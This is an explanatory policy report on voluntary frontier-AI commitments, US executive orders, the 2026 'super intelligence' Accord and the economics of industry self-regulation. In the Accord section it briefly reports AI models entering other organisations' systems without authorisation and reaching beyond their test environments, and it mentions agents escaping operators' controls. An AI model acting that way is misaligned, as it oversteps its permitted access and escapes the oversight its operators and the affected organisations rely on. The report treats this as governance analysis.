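# How voluntary industry governance of frontier AI relates to government executive action

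## Voluntary plans and executive action: the basic concepts

Voluntary industry governance of frontier AI consists of the plans, promises and agreements through which companies building the most capable AI systems limit their own conduct without a legal requirement to do so. Executive action is what a president or federal agency does without new legislation, such as issuing an order or directive, making a request, signing a contract or appointing an official. The two have developed alongside each other in the United States since July 2023, largely because there is no comprehensive federal AI law. Congress had still not passed one when the law firm Lathrop GPM reviewed the newest presidential order in June 2026.

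A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability level of the day. These companies write most of the safety rules for their own models, and the government can encourage those rules, rely on them, or override them.

### What a developer governs by itself

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law does not require a company to make and that is not legally binding by itself. A company that breaks one may still violate a law written for another purpose, such as a ban on deceiving customers. President Biden brokered the first large American set of AI commitments in July and September 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that six companies signed with President Trump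 on 29 September 2026, is also a voluntary commitment.

Pledges tend to be short and general. Developers give the details in frontier safety frameworks, which are plans that link dangerous capability levels to safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's April 2025 plan, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Staff measure the model's performance on relevant tasks, and an internal safety group reviews the results. Under the plan, OpenAI does not release a "High" model until it judges that its protections, such as filters on dangerous answers, have cut the risk of severe harm far enough. OpenAI set the threshold, runs the test, and can amend the plan.

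Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government body or another outsider examine a model, often before its public release (pre-release testing), on agreed terms about confidentiality and access. The outsider learns things that the company might not publish. It can also stop a release if the terms allow it, but a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sign.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and widens access later. The early recipients are trusted partners, usually organisations that need to repair their own security before attackers get the same tool. This matters most for models that are good at finding software flaws, since criminals could exploit the same flaws that a hospital's engineers, for example, could use the model to find and patch.

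### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, but everyone accepts that presidents have this power. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide written for Congress, explains that an order has legal force only if it draws on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

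In practice, an executive order binds a private company only where Congress has already given the president power over companies like it. Richards's example is the Defense Production Act, which President Trump used in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running.

The leading case on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because no statute or constitutional provision authorised the seizure. Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which held that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when the act goes against Congress's expressed or implied will. When Congress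 has been silent, the president's power is in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on legal theory. If no statute authorised it, an order forcing AI developers to submit their models would fall in that zone at best.

President Trump's EO 14409 of 2 June 2026, *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, covers frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. Every duty in its section on frontier models falls on officials. Named agencies must build a classified test of cyber capability and design a voluntary framework, both within 60 days. Developers "would be able to" ask whether a model passes the threshold and give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The president also wrote that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A closing clause,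 standard in such orders, denies everyone an enforceable right against the government. A developer that stays out therefore breaks no law, and one that joins cannot sue under the order if officials fall short.

Practice may drift from this legal position. Lathrop GPM warned clients that the classified benchmarks and access windows could effectively become compliance expectations. This seems right to me as a general caution about voluntary arrangements with the government, though it was a forecast at the time.

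The order of 29 September 2026 on vocabulary shows the same limit. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the president told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Officials have to comply, but the order doesn't bind companies. The president also could not change the definition of artificial intelligence in the US Code himself. Crowell & Moring notes that he asked for draft legislation within 60 days to change it.

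Funding and implementation also limit executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes that an order cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated, and that signing an order does not guarantee the intended result. President Obama ordered a first step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week in office, but it was still open fifteen years later, in 2024.

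Orders are also easy to undo, because a later president can revoke one immediately with a new order, without asking Congress. In 1992 the first President Bush required federal contractors to tell workers that they need not join a union; Clinton reversed this in 1993, the second President Bush restored it in 2001, and Obama reversed it again in 2009. In AI policy, President Biden signed EO 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code notes that CustomsMobile reproduces. Revoking an order ends its instructions to agencies but does not by itself cancel a promise that a company made to the public.

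### Statutes, rules, contracts and requests

A statute binds whomever Congress names in it and lasts until a later statute changes it. A president can only ask Congress for one, as President Trump did in March 2026 with a national legislative framework for AI. His order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws had the same limit. He could tell the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and call for a federal law that would displace them (preemption), but Lathrop GPM told its clients that the state laws stay enforceable until courts rule or Congress acts.

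An agency rule also binds private firms if a statute authorizes the agency to make it. The agency normally has to publish a draft and take public comments first, so a rule takes longer to issue or repeal than an order. Guidance looks similar to a rule but isn't binding. On 16 October 2026, three federal bodies published ten practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls, and the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes all ten as voluntary.

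A contract binds a company because the company agreed to it. In a government contract, the government acts as a customer, and a large customer can ask for a lot. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists May 2026 agreements under which eight AI companies would deploy their systems on the military's classified networks. Purchasing policy can also influence developers indirectly. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president barred federal agencies in July 2025 from using AI models with "ideological biases". That order was addressed to the agencies, but it gives developers that want federal sales a strong reason to meet its requirements.

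An informal request has no legal force. Officials call a meeting, ask for something and perhaps agree on a date. On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the Accord's signatories, who agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Missing that date would not by itself break any law. Companies often agree to such requests anyway because the government also buys their products and can investigate them.

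### Four relations between company plans and government

Government *convenes* a voluntary arrangement when officials bring companies together and get them to promise something jointly. The 2023 commitments and the Accord both began this way. The companies must keep the promises, but the White House chooses which companies to invite and on what occasion, and has a large say in what the promises cover.

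An arrangement *substitutes* for regulation when officials treat it as a reason not to make binding rules. Evidence of their intent matters because a pledge can also be a stopgap while Congress drafts a law. At the launch of the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But Crowell & Moring quotes the Accord as allowing that legislation may make sense "over time".

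A company's plan *depends* on government when the company cannot carry it out alone. Under EO 14409, for example, the cyber threshold is classified and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. However thoroughly a developer tests its own model, it cannot know whether it has a "covered frontier model" without asking the government.

Government *overrides* a plan when it compels a developer to do what the plan forbids, or forbids what the plan allows. For example, an agency might demand access to a model that the developer has decided to withhold. The steel case shows the limit of this power, since compulsion without legal authority fails in court. Government usually needs much less authority to refuse to buy from a company, and the refusal may harm the company as much as compulsion would.

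Several of these relations can apply to the same arrangement at once. For example, officials convened the Accord, and it may also be a substitute for a statute.

### The federal bodies

- The White House offices include the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser, both of whom advise on carrying out EO 14409. The Super Intelligence Force, a group created to coordinate federal AI policy, reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.
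- The Commerce Department houses CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models on about $10 million a year, a figure from the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*; by October 2026 its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- The National Security Agency, the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), decides which models are covered frontier models.
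- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse, set up under EO 14409, through which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair.
- The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, and its chairman is one of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: AI companies make the first of the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House.
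- September 2023: More companies join the 2023 commitments.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs EO 14110.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes EO 14110.
- 23 January 2025: President Trump orders the drafting of an AI Action Plan.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI.
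- July 2025: The White House releases the AI Action Plan.
- July 2025: President Trump signs the order on ideological bias in AI models that federal agencies use.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier developers' safety frameworks.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House publishes its national legislative framework for AI.
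- April 2026: CAISI's new director loses the post within days.
- May 2026: The Department of War announces agreements with eight AI companies.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs EO 14409.
- 3 August 2026: The White House announces that the voluntary testing framework is final, without publishing it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
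- 29 September 2026: Six companies and President Trump sign the Accord.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump orders agencies to use the term "super intelligence".
- 4 October 2026: President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- 16 October 2026: Three federal bodies publish ten voluntary practices for AI incidents.
- 3 December 2026: Administration officials and the Accord's signatories set dates for its controls.
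- 31 December 2026: The signatories' agreed date for forming internal teams and hiring external auditors.

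## Pledges made at the White House, and whether companies keep them

Two presidents have asked AI companies to sign safety pledges. The Biden White House collected eight promises from sixteen companies between July 2023 and July 2024, and President Trump signed the Accord with six companies on 29 September 2026. Neither text includes a penalty for companies that break their commitments.

Both times, the White House chose which companies to approach, the companies signed a short text, and officials publicised it. Each company then decided for itself what counted as keeping its pledge. Such a pledge can still change what companies do, but outsiders need some way to see whether it has.

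### The eight promises of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list the signatories in three rounds:

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.
- July 2024: Apple, after it launched its Apple Intelligence product.

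The White House set out the promises in a three-page document. Every company made essentially the same eight:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming). The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber attacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias.
2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
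3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, against theft by outsiders or employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short, and which uses suit them.
7. Research the risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
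8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and support the training of students and workers.

Some of these promises are much more specific than others. Companies agreed that only employees who need model weights for their jobs would have access to them, which a security inspector could check. The seventh promise includes "protecting children", but it is unclear when a company has done enough to keep it.

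The July 2023 promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. When a second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. The promises could then cover new models from companies such as Salesforce, even if those companies never built the most powerful model in the world.

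The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, but Congress has still not passed a law to replace the promises. Wang and colleagues note that the promises outlasted Biden's executive order on AI.

Even so, the White House kept adding signatories. Its fact sheet of 26 July, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), announced the last signature together with new federal guidance on the risks of generative AI.

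### What companies could show by the end of 2024

The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so Wang and colleagues devised their own test. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the commitments, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents, gathered up to 31 December 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what the phrase described. The researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analyses.

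Two of the researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams" without explaining what that meant. The researchers decided that to pass, a company must name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection did so.

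The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the two-month head start probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on frontier AI safety, also took the top six places. If the researchers are right, the high scores partly reflect which companies the White House approached first, and are weaker evidence that the pledge changed companies' behaviour.

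Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, whether the average used is the 17% in the paper's abstract or the 22.9% in its results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers list among the companies that scored zero but give full marks in their table. The error hardly affects the overall average, which would fall from 53.3% to 52.7% without Palantir's three points.

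Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses had the next lowest average, at 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. These low scores are surprising because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them. Even fewer companies earned the point for sharing information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

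Companies scored highest on marking AI-made audio and images, with an average of 92.2%. That average is inflated because half of the companies did not make audio or image models and received most of their points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

### The limits of public evidence

All of these scores measure what companies disclosed. Only the sixth promise required them to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. For example, it might protect its model weights well but not describe its methods because the details would help a thief. A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise.

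A company could earn a point without fully keeping its promise, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even when the company did other things that worked against them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But the researchers also say that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

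Public documents also can't show what a company would have done without the pledge. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but they would have a commercial reason to do that anyway.

Companies' own accounts of their compliance need checking too. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding software bugs, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that matches each of its commitments with the actions it has taken, which other companies could easily do too.

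A year after the first signatures, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and reporting. Wang and colleagues say that their later findings largely agree with hers. Since Heikkilä relied on companies' answers and Wang and colleagues relied on published documents, the agreement gives some support to the broad picture of uneven compliance, but less to any particular percentage.

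### Who signed the Accord

The Accord followed a run of security incidents. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Some technology leaders had also suggested slowing frontier model development.

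President Trump met a large group of technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026. Six of them signed. Five of their companies had also signed the 2023 commitments, so Wang and colleagues' scores give some idea of their records:

| Company | Who signed the Accord | Score on the 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, president | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | 80.0% |
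| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | 76.7% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | 66.7% |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | 50.0% |
| xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive | Did not sign in 2023 |

According to Hindustan Times, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir also attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had all signed the 2023 commitments. The missing signatures from Microsoft and Amazon matter most, because both companies develop AI models and had scored well above average on the earlier pledge.

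### What the companies agreed to do

The president published the Accord on Truth Social, his social media platform, as one page of text and one page of signatures. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to put in place:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also has to ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
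2. **An internal oversight team.** This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **An independent board committee.** A committee of the company's directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

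If a model escapes its test environment and reaches the internet, the first layer should detect the escape and stop it. The internal team should find out why the barrier failed and have it repaired, while the external auditor should check whether the monitoring would catch another escape. The board committee should hear about the failure from people other than the engineers responsible for it. Large companies check their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal staff, outside auditors and a committee of directors.

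The third layer has a weakness. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with modest controls could get a favourable report as long as those controls worked as designed. The value of the audits will depend on the standards behind them.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns because the companies are competitors.

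The Accord also raises the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies added that they were committed to the four layers whether or not the law required them. The Accord's promises have no end date and are less closely tied to legislation than the 2023 commitments, which the companies expected regulation to replace eventually.

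The Accord's reach is also unclear. Its text refers to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but only six companies signed it. Crowell & Moring points out that many more companies deploy models than train them, and that these deployers may or may not adopt the same controls.

### The order to say "super intelligence"

The president signed his order on vocabulary the same day as the Accord. The order covers the executive branch's correspondence, communications and non-statutory documents. The White House argued that current systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

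The new name can mislead readers because AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses human abilities. The Accord uses the term broadly to refer to AI, as *AISN #83* explains (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so the companies' promises apply to the frontier models they are training and selling now.

The order has few direct legal effects. It is not retroactive, so agencies do not need to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. Crowell & Moring expects that government contractors may have to adapt as the new term appears in contracts and requests for information. The draft definition, which officials had to prepare by 28 November, is more important. If Congress adopted a new definition, it could change which systems existing federal laws cover. The name may not catch on with the public. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 53% of respondents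 preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

### The two pledges compared

| | The 2023 commitments | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Specificity** | Eight promises, from precise limits on access to model weights to a general promise to protect children. No test of completion. | Four layers of control that each company must have. No definition of a qualified auditor and no set testing method. |
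| **Verifiability** | No monitoring mechanism. Outsiders depend on what companies publish. | An outside auditor, whom the company hires, reports to a committee of its board. |
| **Deadline** | Companies undertook to start immediately and continue until regulation took over. | None in the text. Officials and signatories added dates on 3 December 2026. |
| **Publication duty** | One promise of the eight covers public reports on models. | None for the audit reports. The December dates include one for announcing a process for internal controls. |
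| **Sanction** | None. | None. |

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by giving an outside auditor a continuing role in checking a company's controls. In 2023, companies promised outside testing of their models, but nobody had to check whether they kept their other promises. The public may learn less from the Accord than it did from the 2023 pledge, however, because the auditor reports to the board and the company doesn't have to publish the findings.

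### Arguments over the Accord

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump also praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership.

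Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies wanted to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. He called the Accord a start that the whole industry could agree on and said, "The idea isn't that this is the only thing that we will ever do", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei, who is much more worried than Zuckerberg about the speed of frontier development, also called it a start.

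This argument has some merit. The signatories compete and disagree about how dangerous their models are, so fewer might have signed a stricter text. Companies can also act on a voluntary pledge without waiting for Congress. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue aims other than minimising their legal risk.

The main objection to the Accord is that it lets companies supervise themselves. Basu described it as the formal adoption of industry self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Crowell & Moring saw a change of direction, because the president had ordered a voluntary system in June through which the government could examine some models before release, but in September he endorsed corporate self-policing even though concern about the models had grown. Congress was already considering the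 FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same ideas as the Accord. A pledge could help such a bill by showing that its requirements are practical, or hurt it by making a law seem unnecessary.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the narrower criticism that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both claim they kept the promise after assessments of very different quality. For example, an auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave a major risk out of its review. Customers could then mistake a narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system.

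Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, so she stands to gain from stricter rules about who may do this work. Her criticism is still a fair reading of the text. Business Standard also notes that the Accord sets up no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships, and state clearly what their reports leave out. She also argues that the standards should be affordable for smaller developers. By the time she wrote, California had adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring notes, but the Accord contains no such process.

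The results of the 2023 pledge suggest a similar remedy. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as sufficient evidence of completion, suit the different kinds of company that sign them, and let the public verify the results. They propose, for instance, that companies publish a report six months after signing. The Accord meets none of these three criteria. For example, Nvidia, best known for its chips, accepted the same four layers as companies whose main business is AI models.

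### What the signatories had done by December 2026

The Accord originally had no deadlines. Officials and company representatives agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. The White House listed SpaceX among the participants in place of xAI, which is also one of Musk's companies. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) and CNA together describe the following dates:

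- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting internal controls in place. It also drafts plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for its controls, and its independent board committee meets to review compliance with the Accord.

Some of these commitments are firmer than others. The companies agreed to hire auditors and have minimum standards, but the White House says only that they "will aim to" hold the board meetings by the end of January. At least in these accounts, the companies did not agree to any penalty for missing a date.

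OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had all accepted the same timetable, but the White House did not describe each company's progress. Neither The News International nor CNA reported that any of them had hired an auditor or held the required board meeting. It is too early to call this a failure, since the first deadline was still four weeks away, but the evidence so far consists of further promises.

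The promises also vary in how much they require. Crowell & Moring notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams, so some signatories may meet that part of the December deadline by giving an existing team a new task. Hiring an outsider to assess the company's controls is probably a bigger change. The minimum standards due in January could address the weakness in the audits by giving auditors something more demanding to test than the controls a company already has. But these standards are internal, and the reported terms do not require companies to publish them.

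The timetable makes the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask a signatory whether it has hired an auditor, and the answer should be yes or no. But the dates do not settle Desai's objection, because a company could hire an auditor on time, give it a narrow assignment and keep the report private.

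## When self-regulation takes the place of regulation

A company that hires an auditor under the Accord takes on a cost that no law requires. Economists who study polluting industries have suggested that firms accept such costs partly because a modest programme of their own may prevent a stricter law. They call this pre-emptive self-regulation, a term unrelated to the preemption of state law by federal law.

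### How a voluntary programme can head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that consumers will organise and lobby for a law against pollution only if the law would benefit them by more than the campaign costs. Firms can make such a campaign less worthwhile by cleaning up some of the pollution first.

Suppose a law would be worth 50 to consumers and a successful campaign for it would cost them 20, leaving them 30 better off. If firms voluntarily deliver 35 of the 50, a law would add only 15, so consumers would not spend 20 to get it. Both sides gain, because consumers have 35 instead of 30 and the firms avoid delivering the other 15. But the firms have no reason to offer as much as 35, since anything slightly above 30 would be enough to prevent the campaign.

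Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat increased. But firms that see conservation groups growing may also fear boycotts or lawsuits, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fearing a new law.

Political scientists call a similar idea the "shadow of hierarchy". The hierarchy is the government's power to legislate, and its shadow is the prospect that the government will use that power if an industry does too little. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental agreements at the European level and found that the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves. They also explain that governments accept self-regulation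 because private firms often know more than officials do in technically complex fields, which is true of frontier AI.

But a credible threat of legislation does not always lead to self-regulation. Niclas Meyer examined self-regulation in European intermodal transport, which moves freight in units that can switch between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission threatened to legislate, the industry believed the threat, and public bodies had a good deal of control over the private negotiations. The threat was counterproductive, even though self-regulation should have flourished under these conditions according to the theory. One possible reason is that a firm losing an argument within its industry may prefer to wait and try again with legislators.

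### A rule for when a programme pays

The firms' side of the bargain comes down to a short calculation. Let K be the cost that a mandate (a binding legal requirement) would impose on them. Let p0 be the probability of a mandate if they do nothing, and p1 the probability if they run a voluntary programme that costs c. Without the programme, their expected cost is p0 × K. With it, their expected cost is c + p1 × K. The programme therefore pays if

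c < (p0 − p1) × K.

The rule assumes that firms care only about average costs and keep paying for the programme even if the government imposes the mandate. The numbers below are illustrative, with K set at 100.

| Situation | p0 | p1 | Most that the firms together would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mandate is a serious possibility | 0.40 | 0.25 | 15 |
| A mandate is unlikely | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2 |
| The programme makes a mandate likelier | 0.05 | 0.10 | Nothing: a free programme would still lose them 5 |

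When a mandate is unlikely, the programme removes 40% of the risk, slightly more than the 37.5% it removes when the threat is serious. But the firms would spend less than a seventh as much on it, because there is so little risk to remove. A government that announces it will not regulate should therefore expect firms to spend little on their promises, at least if their only motive is to avoid regulation.

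Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, reaches a similar conclusion from the government's side. In the agreements he analyses, officials offer firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier economists had treated these agreements as a cheap and superior way to pre-empt inefficient regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible.

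### Why each firm would rather let the others pay

The limit of 15 applies to an industry that decides as a single body. Suppose instead that six firms decide separately, and each would bear a sixth of the mandate's cost and contribute a sixth of the programme's effect. One firm's participation then lowers the probability of a mandate by 0.025, which is worth 2.5 to the industry. The firm gets only a sixth of that benefit, about 0.42, and the other five get the rest whether or not they participate.

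So each firm would spend up to 0.42, and the six together would spend 2.5 instead of 15. Economists call this free-riding. If the Accord makes a federal law less likely, Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign it, benefit as much as the signatories, which now have to hire auditors.

Free-riding is weaker when one firm has a lot at stake. A firm that expected to bear half of the mandate's cost would gain 1.25 from its own participation, three times as much as a firm that expected to bear a sixth. Free-riding is also weaker when a single refusal would end the whole programme. Each of the six firms then protects the full reduction of 0.15, which is worth 2.5 to it, and the industry can again raise 15. A president who invites a few famous companies to sign a document in public moves them towards this second situation, since everyone would notice if one were absent.

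### When firms oppose even a voluntary scheme

In the table's last row, the programme raises the probability of a mandate from 5% to 10%. A voluntary programme can do this by laying the groundwork for a law. For example, officials need tests, trained staff and secure ways to receive a model to run a voluntary review of AI models. Once those exist, Congress can make the review compulsory by changing a few words, and it is harder to argue that the review is impractical.

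A firm that fears this outcome has a reason to oppose a scheme that places no burden on it today. The same reasoning may explain why David Sacks, the president's adviser, objected to voluntary review of frontier models. It would also explain why EO 14409 expressly rules out reading its voluntary framework as authority for mandatory licensing. That clause limits what officials can do under the order, but it offers less protection than it seems to because Congress remains free to legislate.

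### What happened in the chemical industry

The rule predicts when firms will start a programme, but not whether they will carry it out. The best-known evidence on follow-through comes from Responsible Care, a programme the main American chemical trade association created in 1989. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

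Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes described what a company should do but let it decide what results to aim for. They required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

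King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), checked whether members became cleaner. Federal law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers could follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

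Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme. Once in it, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on the researchers' measure of relative emissions. This gap was small, about a ninth of the measure's standard deviation, but statistically significant (p < 0.01).

King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which controls for any fixed differences between firms. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This second test had limited statistical power because it relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and most did neither. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other firms, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

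Toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by nearly half across the industry. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction increased by about 11 percentage points, while members' increased by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

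Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names two problems besides free-riding. One is adverse selection, where poor performers join a programme to benefit from its reputation. The other is moral hazard, where members stop trying because nobody can see whether they do the work. Responsible Care was vulnerable to both. By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

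King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with the nuclear power industry, where a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants. The institute twice gave its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them, so the regulator may not be the only reason the institute succeeded.

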